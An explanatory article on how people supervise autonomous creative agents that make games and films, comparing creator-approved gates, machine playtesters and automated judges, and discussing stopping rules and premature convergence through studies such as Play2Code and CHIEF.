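# Human supervision of autonomous creative agents

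## What a creative agent is and where a person can enter its loop

A creative agent is an AI system that plans, makes and revises a creative work over many steps without a person directing each one. The work may be a game, film, song, story or website design. Most such systems are built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Ordinary software around the model lets it run code, call an image generator or open a browser. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, the developer fixes the sequence of steps in advance, while in an agent, the model's output determines the next step.

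A creative agent is software that runs the same model again and again. Each time, the model receives the original request, a summary of what has happened so far and the result of the latest action. It returns some reasoning and a further action, which the software carries out. In creative work, these steps add up to a larger cycle, called the loop, in which the agent makes a version, evaluates it and revises it. One pass through the loop is a round. Franceschelli and Musolesi point out that the loop closely resembles the psychologist Teresa Amabile's account of human creativity, in which a person generates responses to a problem and evaluates them until one succeeds. Most disputes about supervision start with the question of what counts as success, which the resemblance does not settle.

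### One game, from prompt to stop

Suppose someone asks for a small browser platform game in which the player jumps between ledges, avoids patrolling enemies and wins by reaching a flag. *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Play2Code that would handle the request roughly as follows.

A game agent writes the first version of a game as a self-contained web page. A second agent, the playtester, plays it with mouse clicks and key presses. The playtester has no access to the code and works from the screen, a game guide and stored notes. After the session, it summarizes what happened and lists fixes. If the enemies stood still, for example, it might suggest checking the condition that starts their patrol. The report is advisory, so the game agent chooses which fixes to make, defer or drop before it revises the page and another round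 begins. In the runs that Huang and colleagues studied, early rounds often exposed basic faults, such as keys that did nothing, and later rounds dealt with finer details such as visual effects.

The loop ends when the playtester judges that the game meets the intent of the prompt, or after a maximum number of rounds. The playtester's verdict is more a matter of opinion than the round limit, and it can end the work before any person has looked at the game.

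### Checks and verdicts

Agents that write conventional software can often rely on a firmer check, the automated test. If an agent is asked for a function that sorts a list of dates, a programmer can write a test beforehand that checks whether the dates come back in order. The test has a fixed answer, is easy to repeat and gives the same result whoever runs it. The agent can revise its code until the test passes, which shows that the function works in the cases the test covers.

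Games have some properties of this sort, such as whether they load or crash. But as Huang and colleagues observe, a game can compile, run and pass every test and still be broken, for example because a button does nothing or a win condition never triggers. *RSIGame* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a study of another game-making agent, examined 48 rounds of revision and found that checking only whether the game still built caught none of the failed revisions.

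Playing the game closes part of this gap. Anyone watching the screen can tell whether the enemies move towards the player, and a rubric, a written list of scoring criteria, can include many such items. Experts recruited by Huang and colleagues wrote 1,548 of them for 200 games. A criterion for whether the chase is fun is harder to write. Savytski, Lei and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for film in *Bridging Creative Intent and Visual Quality*: tests can guide an agent that writes code, but a video needs subjective feedback about its plot, scenes and narrative. A shot can last exactly as long as the script specifies and still drag, and a cut that is too slow for a chase may be right for a funeral. Whether the pacing works depends on the surrounding scenes and on what the filmmaker wants.

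An engineer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described having the same difficulty with web design in a March 2026 company post. Whether a layout feels polished or generic is a judgement call that no software test can settle. Developers therefore turn to an automated judge, a model that scores or compares works on such qualities. How well these judges recognise good work is disputed.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026), a catalogue unconnected with Play2Code, uses this difference to classify designs by how they end. A Self-Heal loop repeats until the work passes an external verifier, such as a test suite. A Generator-Critic loop ends on a subjective judgement of quality. Huang and Zhou advise keeping Generator-Critic loops short, and report that systems in production usually settle after one or two critiques. Without a quality threshold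 or a limit on rounds, the agent may over-edit the work or alternate between versions. By this classification, Play2Code ends on a subjective judgement, with a round limit as a fallback.

A verdict of this kind can rest on very little evidence. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) lists common stopping signals, including a model emitting the word DONE and a critic model rating the answer plausible. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed what ends a run in 17 widely used frameworks for building agents. In the toolkits from OpenAI and Anthropic, the run ends when the model returns output that requests no further tool. Developers can also cap the number of turns, but reaching the cap is not evidence that the work is complete.

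### Where a person can come in

The loop does not determine where a person enters it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, since a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each action. They rank five user roles by increasing agent autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator makes the plan and calls on the agent for help, so the agent is not yet a creative agent in the sense above. A collaborator does part of the work. People who leave the making to the agent can still take part in several ways.

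A person can state their intent beforehand, in the prompt, in reference pictures or in a rubric. This takes their attention only once but affects every later round, sometimes in unplanned ways. The Anthropic engineer put the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" into the grading criteria and found that it pushed the designs towards one look.

A person can approve the agent's work at gates, points where the agent must wait for a decision. CHIEF, the film-making system that Savytski and colleagues built, has a mode in which the creator must approve every refinement and regeneration. Their reason is that the system builds each clip from still images called keyframes, and a new version of one keyframe can disrupt the continuity of later scenes.

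Reviewing finished rounds is a looser form of supervision. The person can comment on a completed version, and the agent uses any comments in the next round. If there are none, the agent continues without waiting.

A person can also advise on request. Wu and colleagues ask the person for a brief, which gives short, high-level guidance on what the work needs next but doesn't say how to do it. Their form has four fields: an objective in one sentence, the reason for pursuing it now, one to three priorities, and up to three things to preserve. This role is close to that of the consultant in Feng and colleagues' scheme, who offers feedback, preferences and direction but may have no way to take over the work.

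Finally, a person can monitor the agent and stop it if needed. In CHIEF's second mode, for videos of about a minute, the system refines the video by itself while the creator watches the changes. *Towards Responsible AI Music* (de Berardinis, Porcaro and colleagues, 2025) calls for "red buttons" that stop a music generator's output if it promotes violence or hatred. Unlike a gate, which prompts the person for a decision, monitoring works only if the person notices the problem.

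These forms can be freely combined, and how often a person is involved matters as much as which form the involvement takes. Feng and colleagues place the approver near the autonomous end of their scale, which fits an agent that seldom asks for approval. A film-making agent that must ask before each change has far less freedom, even though its user is also an approver.

Policy documents use a coarser vocabulary. In its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), an expert group appointed by the European Commission named three approaches to oversight: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. A person in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle, as the creator does at CHIEF's gates. A person on the loop, in the usual sense, supervises a running system and steps in when necessary. A person in command oversees the system's activity as a whole, which in a studio would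 include deciding whether to use the agent on a project at all. Usage varies. For example, de Berardinis and colleagues take "on the loop" to mean human feedback that improves a system over time. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes the lack of a well-defined meaning for "in the loop" as a recognised problem, so it is usually clearer to say what the person does and how often.

### When the loop ends and what the work becomes

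Stopping concerns when the loop ends, while convergence concerns what the work has become by then. Either can go wrong without the other.

An endless loop keeps acting and spending with no effective limit. For example, a game agent might rewrite the jump physics and replay the level all night, with no cap on rounds. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that repetition is normal in agents and that the fault lies in a limit that is missing or does not cover the path that repeats. In one published project the paper examines, a loop continued for as long as the model kept requesting web searches, and nothing guaranteed that it would stop. The code added each exchange to the message history and sent the longer history back to the model. Its break statement ended only an inner loop, so the outer one carried on.

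Premature stopping means ending the loop while the agent could still make worthwhile improvements, as when it hands over the platform game once the title screen works. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a scientific research agent that ended its run after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had produced a hypothesis but no experiment, and it said it was ready for the next instruction. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines premature termination as stopping before the output satisfies the required end conditions. That definition is easy to apply when the conditions include a working experiment, but nobody can write down an equivalent condition for a game's appeal. Someone has to judge whether another round would be worthwhile, and agents sometimes stop too early and sometimes continue too long.

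Premature convergence means settling on an early or generic idea before exploring better ones. By the second round, the platform game has become a copy of a familiar one, and the later rounds, which may run for hours, all polish that copy. The Anthropic engineer describes a case in which the agent eventually abandoned a conventional design. Asked to make a website for a Dutch art museum, the agent had by the ninth round produced a clean, dark, well-finished landing page that was largely what the engineer expected. In the tenth round, it scrapped the page and rebuilt the site as a three-dimensional room, with paintings on the walls and doorways between the galleries. If the loop had been limited to nine rounds, it would have delivered the conventional page. But the loop had been running normally throughout those rounds, so continued work had not been enough to keep the design from settling.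 The engineer singled out this case as notable, so it doesn't show how often such late changes occur.

A stall is a run of rounds in which no new version beats the best one so far. Wu and colleagues compare the current game with the stored best version every three rounds, and they count three comparisons in a row without a new best, or nine rounds, as a stall. In their fighting game *Alley Brawlers*, new best versions appeared at rounds three and nine, and none had followed by round eighteen. They call this state saturation or convergence, but it differs from convergence as defined here, because a stalled game may be highly original and a generic one may still be improving. A stall alone is not enough to identify its cause. The game may be finished, the agent may be stuck, or the automated judge may be missing improvements that a player would notice at once.

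### Applying standards and changing them

Every judgement in the loop relies on some standard of good work. *Developing Creativity* (Jennings, 2008) argues that a system needs creative autonomy before people can credit it with more than its programmer's creativity, and sets three conditions for that autonomy. The system must be able to evaluate a work without consulting anyone at that moment, although it may gather opinions at other times. It must start and guide changes to its own standards without anyone directing when or how. Neither its evaluations nor its changes to its standards may be purely random.

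Play2Code partly meets the condition on evaluation, since its playtester reaches a verdict without asking a person. But the playtester judges against the intent of a prompt that a person wrote, and it has no authority to replace that standard. The Anthropic engineer wrote four criteria (design quality, originality, craft and functionality), gave more weight to the first two, and calibrated the evaluator to match personal preferences. Under those criteria the agents could work for up to four hours. In RSIGame the agent adds to the list of problems to investigate as it plays, but a human or another model writes the brief that sets new aims for a stage of development. All of these agents can finish a piece of work, but none of them decides what good work is. Franceschelli and Musolesi use a different argument to reach a compatible conclusion: agents can now evaluate their own output and return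 it or keep working, but they lack motivation of their own, intention, and learning that carries over from one task to the next.

Jennings also thought that a system that learned from a single critic would end up with a distorted reflection of that person's standards, and that the critic could keep manipulating it until it produced standards the critic liked. He suggested that a society of several critics might make a system harder to steer, but left the idea for others to test. Reflecting one person's standards is a failure for a researcher who hopes to build an independent artist, but it is much of what a director wants from an agent if her film is to be recognisably her own. She would find it a nuisance if the agent revised her standards unasked.

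Most current proposals side with the director on where standards come from, but they differ on how often a person should return to apply them. Savytski and colleagues want the creator to decide at every step of a longer film, because the creative direction belongs to the creator. Huang and colleagues replace the reviewer with a machine tester, because agents now produce games faster than people can play them. Wu and colleagues let the agent work alone and have a person or a stronger model give it a brief only when progress stalls.

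## The case for letting the creator decide at every step

A film or a song realises somebody's intention, and that person is best placed to judge whether a given version succeeds. If a director wants a chase to feel clumsy, a smoother chase makes her film worse, even if most viewers would enjoy it more. Savytski and colleagues argue that developers of earlier video systems copied the closed loop from programming and replaced the automated test with a reward model. Developers train a reward model on many people's choices so that it can predict which of two works people would like better. It can steer an agent towards what viewers like on average, but a video may serve its maker's purpose in ways that average preferences don't reflect.

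### Average taste and one person's intention

In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested how reward models score images when a request goes against common taste. They took 300 ordinary image captions and had a language model rewrite each one to ask for qualities that people usually mark down, such as poor lighting, blurred detail or a negative mood. Image generators made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption, and each reward model scored both against the rewritten caption. The reward model HPSv3 scored the picture that fitted the request higher only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. BLIP, which matches images to text and was not trained to judge taste, scored it higher more than 96% of the time, so the captions were not too hard to follow.

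Emotions gave a similar result. When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 scored the angry version of a picture above the happy version in only 19% of cases. This is partly because its training data included only pairs of pictures on which annotators agreed with more than 95% confidence, which excluded the disagreements in which unusual tastes would show up.

Some other reward models did much better, including PickScore, which was correct 85% of the time. The result is therefore evidence against letting a score for average taste overrule the creator, and weaker evidence against automated judges in general. Guo and colleagues accept that a system may follow majority taste by default, as long as it complies when a user asks for something else.

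The artists Vitaly Komar and Alex Melamid had already tried painting by majority. Dia's *Director's Introduction* to the project's website recounts that they hired a polling firm to survey Americans' taste in pictures, and in 1994 began painting *America's Most Wanted* and *America's Least Wanted* from the results. The critical essay *Poll Stars* calls the poll's conclusions banal and the art "wretched", and suggests that the higher purpose was to make people imagine something like the opposite. The paintings work as satire, but the satire came from the artists rather than the poll.

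If the creator's standard should govern the work, writing down her wishes at the start and leaving the agent to it might not be enough. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood's theory of art suggests why. His *The Meaning of Craft* defines craft as "the power to produce a preconceived result" and separates it from art proper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collingwood's Aesthetics* explains that art proper is expression, through which the artist comes to know a state of mind. On this account, a prompt can hold only the part of the intention that the creator knew about before work began. She discovers the rest as she looks at versions and finds them wrong.

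A lot of commercial work is craft in Collingwood's sense, though. A client who wants a thirty-second product film in the house style may be able to specify nearly everything in advance, which weakens the argument for constant involvement.

In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (The New Yorker, 2024), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang estimates, deliberately simplifying, that a ten-thousand-word story takes about ten thousand choices, while a hundred-word prompt contains about a hundred. If the person supplies only the prompt, the model fills in the rest. A creator who steps in at every stage can make at least the choices she cares about herself. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026), a survey of systems that produce media and other artefacts, reaches a similar practical conclusion, that narrative intent, dramatic coherence, style and pacing need the creator's judgement as well as automated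 checks.

### How CHIEF divides the work

CHIEF, Savytski and colleagues' film-making system, processes the creator's script as a series of eight-second clips. For each clip, a language model writes one prompt for still images and another for motion, repeating the same descriptions of characters and places to keep them consistent. An image generator makes the keyframes, and a video generator fills in the movement between them. Each clip starts with the keyframe that ended the previous one, which helps the clips join smoothly. Stills take much less computing than video, so the creator can judge composition and mood before generating any footage.

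Simulated viewers then comment on the keyframes and clips. Each is a language model with a persona, which is a short description of how one real person writes and what they notice. The system builds an ordinary viewer from 30 comments by one YouTube user, and a critic from published film reviews. It drafts the persona with one model call, criticises the draft with another and rewrites it with a third.

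Dozens of these viewers produce far more feedback than anyone wants to read. Another model splits it into separate issues and labels each by type (narrative, pacing, character, visual or technical) and by urgency. The creator gets a list of the most-reported issues in order of urgency, each with a one-sentence summary, three sample complaints and a count of its support. She then describes in ordinary language what she wants changed. A component that Savytski and colleagues call the Refiner rewrites the prompts, and the system regenerates the images or clips.

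A list of the issues that simulated viewers report most often is a kind of average of viewers' preferences. It fits the argument from intent only when the creator can ignore it, and in CHIEF's autonomous mode there is no creator at that point in the loop. Instead, a planner model takes the ranked issues and orders the repairs, starting with structural ones, such as where a character stands, and leaving stylistic ones, such as lighting, for a later pass. The original script serves as the reference point, and another agent checks that the revised prompts are consistent with one another.

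One of the short videos that Savytski and colleagues made in this mode follows a man travelling to an interview. Over five rounds, 20 simulated critics and 30 simulated ordinary viewers gave feedback on it. The loop filled a half-empty station platform with commuters and removed a stray light from a phone and a bag floating in mid-air. The critics also found the story predictable, but the improvements that Savytski and colleagues describe are all to crowds, blur and stray objects. They conclude that simulated feedback on its own mostly produces local and technical improvements, and they note that rounds which removed old faults also added new ones.

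The ten-minute film runs to about 75 eight-second clips, and a character from scene 2 should look the same in scene 11. A team of high-school students with no film-making experience wrote the script, in which an AI assistant, EVA, begins by rescuing people and ends by implanting chips to control them. In this creator-gated mode, the students decided when to call for feedback, regenerate a keyframe, generate clips or rewrite the script. They could also pick an earlier keyframe as a visual reference, and the Refiner then worked from that picture instead of the script.

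The first keyframe for EVA's central scene showed a blue-lit laboratory with people in white coats. Feedback from a simulated critic flagged generic science-fiction tropes, but the students decided what should replace them, changing the setting, composition and style over three rounds. The final picture shows a tense break-in under red light, with signs of a struggle at the door. Savytski and colleagues report no autonomous version of the film, so it's unclear how far the planner would have got with the same script.

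### What the school screening measured

Teachers, students and parents at a local high school watched two versions of the film, one with no refinement and one that had gone through the full CHIEF process. Twenty attendees rated both on a scale of 1 to 5 and wrote comments. The unrefined version averaged 2.4 and the refined one 4.1. Viewers found the refined film easier to follow, although some still noticed inconsistent dialogue and changes in the characters' looks.

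The gap is large, but the students' decisions may not have caused it. The refined version also benefited from simulated feedback, rewritten prompts and repeated attempts at the images, none of which the baseline had. The screening did not include a third version refined by the planner alone, which would have helped separate the students' contribution from the effect of refinement itself.

Savytski and colleagues do not report hiding which version was which or varying the order, so viewers may have known which one the makers had worked on for longer. They also do not say whether the audience knew the makers. High-school students made the film, five of the paper's seven authors are at high schools, and the screening took place at one, so some raters may well have been friends, teachers or parents. Raters who wanted to be kind would have raised both scores, and they could have widened the gap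 if they knew which version had taken more effort.

The audience score is also a poor test of the argument from intent. It averages viewers' preferences, and according to that argument, such an average can't settle whether a film succeeds. A suitable test would ask the students which version came closer to the film they had in mind, but Savytski and colleagues report no such rating.

Other studies have asked creators about control. *AnimAgents* (2025) describes a system for planning animations that lets users select and change a single element without altering the rest. Users rated the system significantly better than a baseline for revising outputs. It also scored higher for full creative control, but that difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). When users felt they lacked control, it was often because the agent that assigns tasks had misjudged a request, as when one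 user wanted a hero image and got a character design.

In *PedaCo-Gen* (2026), 23 education experts used a system that let them correct a teaching video's script and visual descriptions before the video was generated. The resulting videos were significantly better than the baselines. An AI reviewer guided the experts' corrections, so here too the human contribution is hard to separate from the machine's.

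### Correcting the machine's reading first

In CHIEF, the image generator interprets the script before the creator sees a keyframe. Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, argue that people should step in sooner. Once people see a polished picture, their thinking tends to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring, and they end up editing the machine's idea instead of developing their own. Wang and Pushkarna's system, the Proactive Co-Creator, therefore shows its interpretation of a prompt before it generates anything.

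Suppose a user types "a cat hosting a party for its bunny friends". The system draws a graph of the scene, with solid borders around things the user mentioned, such as the cat, and dashed borders around things the model added, such as a patio. The user can delete the patio, choose the cat's breed or change how the items relate. The system also shows three questions, each with several possible answers and a "You Decide" button for leaving the choice to the system. Another panel lists lighting, art style and camera angle. A separate setting controls how freely the model adds details, and at the highest level it might add a disco ball. Before generation, the user can compare the original prompt with the expanded one and edit it again.

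Wang and Pushkarna tested the system on eight of their colleagues at Google DeepMind, five of whom worked in AI research or engineering. After a ten-minute demonstration, each participant spent half an hour making whatever they liked, then filled in a questionnaire on which 3 meant the system had left a feeling unchanged and 5 meant it had strengthened the feeling. Sense of agency averaged 4.09 and control 3.89. Ownership, the feeling that the work is one's own, averaged only 3.22, and authorship, the willingness to claim public credit for it, averaged 2.75.

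Half the participants felt strong ownership and half felt little, a split that the ownership figure doesn't show. One person in the first group considered himself the author regardless. In the second group, one participant had picked from a set of options at every stage, and by the end he no longer knew whether the result was what he had wanted. Another had started without an idea of her own and thought that bringing one might have made a difference. A third felt no ownership of any AI output, and said a logo that had appeared in one of hers reminded her of the real artists behind the training data.

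The study had only eight participants and no comparison group, so it can't be conclusive. Participants also compared the system with their usual tools from memory, and they learned before the questionnaire that it concerned their sense of agency. Still, their disagreement counts against the expectation that more decisions produce more ownership. Some participants made many decisions and felt that the work was not theirs. Their sense of ownership seems to have depended partly on who framed the choices and whether they had arrived with something to make.

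One designer also missed the older way of making something visual, looking at it and responding. With this system he had to imagine what the prompt would produce. His complaint is close to Collingwood's view of art, and it suggests that correcting the system's interpretation beforehand can't replace looking at versions later. CHIEF's keyframes are a reasonable compromise, since they give the creator something to react to while changes are still easy to make.

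### Gates in a working studio

In *Dream Machine*, Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) argue for human review from practical experience. Woodbridge, who runs a studio of about fifty people, says that agents confidently produce the wrong thing, such as a character with the wrong eye colour or music in the wrong key, and that the remedy with current systems is "human review at every gate". Small errors also build up over a long task, so a slight misreading in the first step becomes a serious one by the tenth.

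Woodbridge adds that agents cannot tell when to stop. Given an open-ended task, they either produce fifty variants of the same thing without settling on one, or produce a single variant and stop. Somebody has to decide when the work is good enough. He thinks almost every working creative already has that skill but hasn't had to use it on software before.

Woodbridge draws all of this from his own work and from conversations with other practitioners, not from measurement. The book does not count how often agents ran on or gave up early, or break the problem down by task or model. It is good evidence that studios meet these problems, but it says little about how common they are.

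For long tasks, Woodbridge and O'Hare advise checking in at intervals rather than constantly, often enough to catch the work before it goes off course but not so often that delegating becomes pointless. They say the time spent on review is the largest single source of studios' feeling that AI was an expensive mistake. Checking at intervals is compatible with gates if the stages between gates are long, but the book leaves the length of those stages to whoever is in charge.

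### Delay and mere approval

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) makes the same complaint about software agents in general. Too much oversight removes the efficiency that people delegate for, and frequent or rushed approval requests can make reviews worse. It proposes letting routine work continue and pausing only where human judgement would materially affect the result. Having to approve each clip in a 75-clip film would be tedious even before reviewer fatigue set in.

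The creator's role may suffer along with her schedule. If the agent proposes everything and she only accepts or rejects its proposals, she is closer to a commissioning editor than to a film-maker. Wang and Pushkarna have a similar worry about tools that show people a finished picture first, and call their users "reactive curators".

CHIEF's design responds to both complaints by letting the creator choose when to ask for feedback, when to regenerate and when to leave a scene alone. Once she triggers a revision, the system rewrites the prompt and makes the new keyframe without asking her again. She can spend an afternoon on the confrontation at EVA's core and accept the first version of a dialogue scene in an office. She also writes the script and describes the changes she wants in her own words, so she does more than approve output.

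This deals well with interruptions but less well with the worry about approval, since a creator who accepts every keyframe at first sight has kept her authority but left most of the decisions to the generator. Delay is an even harder objection to answer. Nothing in the gated mode regenerates until the creator asks for it, so the students' film made no progress whenever they were in class. That delay is tolerable for one film that its makers care about, but hardly for a studio with hundreds of generated games to review.

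## The case for replacing the human reviewer with machine testers

A studio that generates games in bulk produces them faster than people can review them. PlaytestArena, the test set that Huang and colleagues built to score game-making agents, contains 200 browser games. At ten minutes a game, one person needs more than 33 hours to play one version of each, and the same time again after every round of revision.

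Supporters of machine testers also argue that reviewers spend much of their time on a new game reporting faults that take little taste to notice, such as a start button that does nothing, enemies that stand still, or a flag at the end of the level that sits behind a wall. Anyone who plays the game can see these faults, so a machine that can play it should find them too. People could then focus on versions that work.

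### What a machine player can find

Huang and colleagues tested whether models could play games through the screen by giving three models and three people the same 118 levels from 20 simple browser games. With up to 20 attempts per level, GPT-5.4 passed 82% of the levels and the people passed 92%. The gap was widest in platform games, where a model that needs a moment to choose each key press mistimes its jumps. With up to ten attempts per level, GPT-5.4 passed 64% of the platform levels and the people passed 87%.

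A tester has to notice what is wrong with a game but doesn't have to win it. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, Maniar and Banatt (2026) measured this ability directly at the game company Riot Games. Their agent, Buddy, plays an unpublished role-playing game called Dogwood. They planted one defect in a copy of each of 48 quests, then told Buddy where to start and whom to talk to, but didn't give it the game's code.

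The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, each found 31 of the 48 planted defects. GPT-6 Astra filed 67 reports. Another model, which had the answer key and the source code, confirmed 66 of them and left one undecided. The confirmed reports included 11 faults that nobody had planted. Besides broken mechanics, the planted defects included 11 problems with communication, balance or presentation, such as misleading directions or a quest log that gives away a twist.

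Machine play can also be cheap. In separate runs with combat effectively switched off, a small model completed the game's main quest for a median of $0.69, while GPT-6 Astra cost $13.60. Once Buddy has completed a quest, a coding agent can turn the record of that session into a script that repeats the useful steps without calling a model. One script finished the whole game in 7.6 minutes. Few human testers would want to replay the game for every new build, but a studio can run the script each time.

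Still, the best models missed 17 of the 48 defects, more than a third. Buddy also gets most of its information directly from the game's data and acts through commands such as "talk to this character", so it can miss faults in the menus and buttons that a player would use. Maniar and Banatt propose Buddy for the most routine testing, which would let people spend their time in the game on "tastemaking" and improvement.

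### What playing adds to the loop

Play2Code's playtester works from the screen, so a broken button stops it as it would stop a person. The playtester never sees the rubric. If it did, the game agent could fix only the listed items and raise its score without improving the rest of the game. A separate automated judge, running on GPT-5.5, plays the finished game with the rubric and marks each criterion as passed or failed.

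On average across three underlying models, games written in a single pass met 29.7% of their criteria. Games from OpenGame, an agent that builds, runs and inspects its games but doesn't play them, met 52.2%, and Play2Code's met 66.8%. Play2Code's gain over OpenGame was smallest with Kimi K2.5, which had also been the weakest player in the earlier test.

But OpenGame and Play2Code differ in more than playtesting, so a better comparison is Play2Code with and without its playtester. Without it, the game agent rereads its own code and reasons about what might fail. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, removing the playtester lowered the score from 72.3% to 58.7%, so rereading code evidently misses a lot that a few minutes of play will expose. Keeping the playtester but removing the system's memory of earlier rounds and games lowered the score less, to 64.1%.

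Play2Code also costs more. On a random tenth of the games, again with GPT-5.4, the average cost per game was about $5 for a single pass, $12 for OpenGame and $17 for Play2Code. For the extra $5 over OpenGame, the studio gets a game that meets about 17 percentage points more of its criteria, which is a good bargain if the criteria describe what the studio cares about.

The scores come from a machine, so Huang and colleagues checked them against people. Three annotators played the builds for all 200 tasks and marked the same criteria, without knowing the judge's verdicts or which method had made each game. The judge was nearly as good as another person at marking this rubric. It agreed with a human annotator on 87.9% of criteria, while the annotators agreed with one another on 91.4%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.66 between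 judge and human and 0.68 between humans.

The rubric made agreement easier by leaving out anything that called for taste. It allowed items such as "the spawn rate increases each wave" but not "the difficulty curve feels right". The agreement therefore covers what happens on the screen, not whether automated judges can also recognise good work.

Huang and colleagues also inspected 50 of the agent's playing sessions to see whether failures came from the game or from the player. In 46 of them, the agent had understood the objective and played sensibly. A playtester could still mistake its own errors for faults in the game. In a platform game, for example, an agent that keeps falling short of a ledge may be unable to tell whether the jump is too hard or it is pressing the keys too late. If it wrongly reports a fault, the game agent may change a jump that was fine.

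The choice of playtester also affects which faults get attention. Most of GPT-5.4's feedback concerned broken functions and unresponsive controls, a comparable share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's concerned pacing, feel and difficulty, and nearly half of Kimi K2.5's concerned visuals. A studio that picks a machine tester therefore also decides, perhaps without realising it, which aspects of its games will improve.

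### Students in the machine's place

Huang and colleagues then compared the machine player with people by having five computer science graduate students replace it on 50 games. All five had some experience of software development and casual gaming. They played each build and wrote freely about what they could and couldn't do, what went wrong and what the game agent should change next. The same student tested a game in every round, up to a limit of five. The game agent kept its usual memory and treated the students' reports as it would have the machine's.

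The students' reports led to higher scores than the machine player's in every round. The difference was small in the early rounds and clearest in the later ones, when students kept finding subtle faults in how a game responded and the machine tended to miss them.

This result is more impressive than it first looks because the rubric counts only observable behaviour. A student who complained that a level was dull could raise the score only if the repair happened to satisfy one of the listed criteria, so any contribution the students made to taste was largely left out. They still did better at finding the kind of fault that machine testers are supposed to handle.

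The students also lacked the machine player's stored notes, which carry lessons from one game to the next. Their observations entered the system only through each round's report. This was probably a small handicap, since people can remember the previous round without a database, and a handicap can't explain why they did better.

The students' lead might come partly from better information. They received the original prompt, while the machine player's listed inputs are screenshots, a fixed set of instructions, stored notes and a game guide that the game agent writes. If the prompt asked for a double jump and the game agent left it out of both the game and the guide, a student could spot the omission, but the machine player might not check for it. Giving the machine player the prompt as well would show how much of the lead came from this difference.

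The choice of games also limits the result. Huang and colleagues sorted their 200 games by how much scores had risen over five rounds of Play2Code and used the middle group, which had gained 10 to 15 points. (They describe the groups as thirds of the 200, but the middle group had only 50 games.) This excluded the games that had improved least with machine feedback, often because the playtester couldn't reliably trigger intricate mechanics, and people might have helped most with those. It also excluded the games that had improved most, which were mostly simpler and might have gained little from human feedback.

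Finally, with only one student per game, the results can't separate the tester's skill from how easy the game was to improve. The study still compares human and machine reports directly within one loop, and the comparison favours the humans. It also suggests that a person adds little in the first round or two, when almost any player will run into the same dead keys, and more once the machine has dealt with those. For games like these, that supports bringing the human reviewer in later, but gives little reason to remove the reviewer altogether.

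### When the playtester calls a game finished

Play2Code's normal stopping rule ends the loop when the playtester reports that it completed the game or reached an ending, and rates its confidence as high. Across the 200 tasks, 93.5% ended before the five-round limit, after an average of 3.24 rounds.

This is a sensible test of whether somebody can get through the game, but a weaker test of whether the game contains everything the prompt asked for. A player can reach the flag in a platform game even if the enemies never move. Such gaps seem to have been common, since Play2Code's finished games still failed about a third of their criteria on average, and the experts had checked that each criterion followed from the prompt.

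The students also found useful repairs that remained after the early rounds, which suggests that work on some games stopped too soon. If another session with the same machine player would have exposed the remaining faults, the studio only needs a stricter stopping rule. But if that player can't detect them, two more rounds would waste money, and the studio needs a better tester or a person.

Some evidence supports a stricter rule. Play2Code's own scores rose steadily through all five rounds in the group of games from which the students' 50 were drawn. If those later versions came from runs that continued past the playtester's verdict, the verdict came too early for many of them. A cleaner experiment would run every game for a fixed number of rounds, record where the playtester would have stopped, and have people compare that version with the last one.

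### Reading a player's taste from play

A system that finds faults more reliably would still need to learn what the player enjoys. A player who can't explain why a level bores her may still leave it early, and the system could learn from that without interrupting her with questions. *Recursive Game Creator* (Chen, Wu et al., 2026) describes a game-making system that tries to do this. Players can also tell it their preferences directly, but they don't have to.

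The system divides the loop among a Designer, a Builder, a Player and a Reviewer, all of them software. The Player writes small programs, called policies, that play the game through its programming interface. The Player needs a model to write a policy but not to run it, so one policy can play many sessions quickly. Policies vary in skill, strategy and willingness to take risks, so one may hurry towards the goal while another explores side areas. In a test scene from a shooting game, 48 of these sessions covered 97.1% of the map.

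Each session leaves a record of actions, events, progress, time spent and how play ended. The Reviewer studies these records alongside screenshots, because a policy that reads the game's data can't detect illegible text on the screen. It aims for a suitable difficulty rather than just a higher success rate, since a game that everyone wins easily may offer no challenge. It also checks for qualities that suit the genre, such as responsive steering in a racing game or coherent dialogue in a visual novel.

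When a person plays, her session supplies the same sort of evidence about her in particular. If she keeps wandering into optional areas, for example, the Reviewer may infer that she is interested in discovery. It writes down the experience she appears to want, the evidence for it, whether she asked for it or the system inferred it, and how much priority it should have. The Designer uses this note to plan the next version, including what to preserve, and the Builder makes that version. The Reviewer then compares evidence from the new and existing versions without being told which is newer, and the system keeps the version the Reviewer picks.

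Chen and colleagues tested the machine-only part of this loop on two benchmarks. On GameCraft-Bench, which scores complete games against rubrics, the model scored 77.9 out of 100 after three rounds, compared with 71.3 without the loop. On GameASG-Bench, which checks whether browser games meet stated requirements, the system passed 25 of 47 tasks and the model alone passed 9. However, the same model passed 26 without the loop at its highest effort setting, so on that benchmark, at least, raising the effort setting was as effective as adding testers.

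Their user study seems to show a more dramatic improvement. Between the first and third rounds, after revisions guided by players' stated or inferred preferences, scores out of 10 rose from 2 to 8 for controls, 1 to 7 for playability, 3 to 6 for depth and 2 to 8 for art. Average playing time rose from 1.5 to 12.4 minutes.

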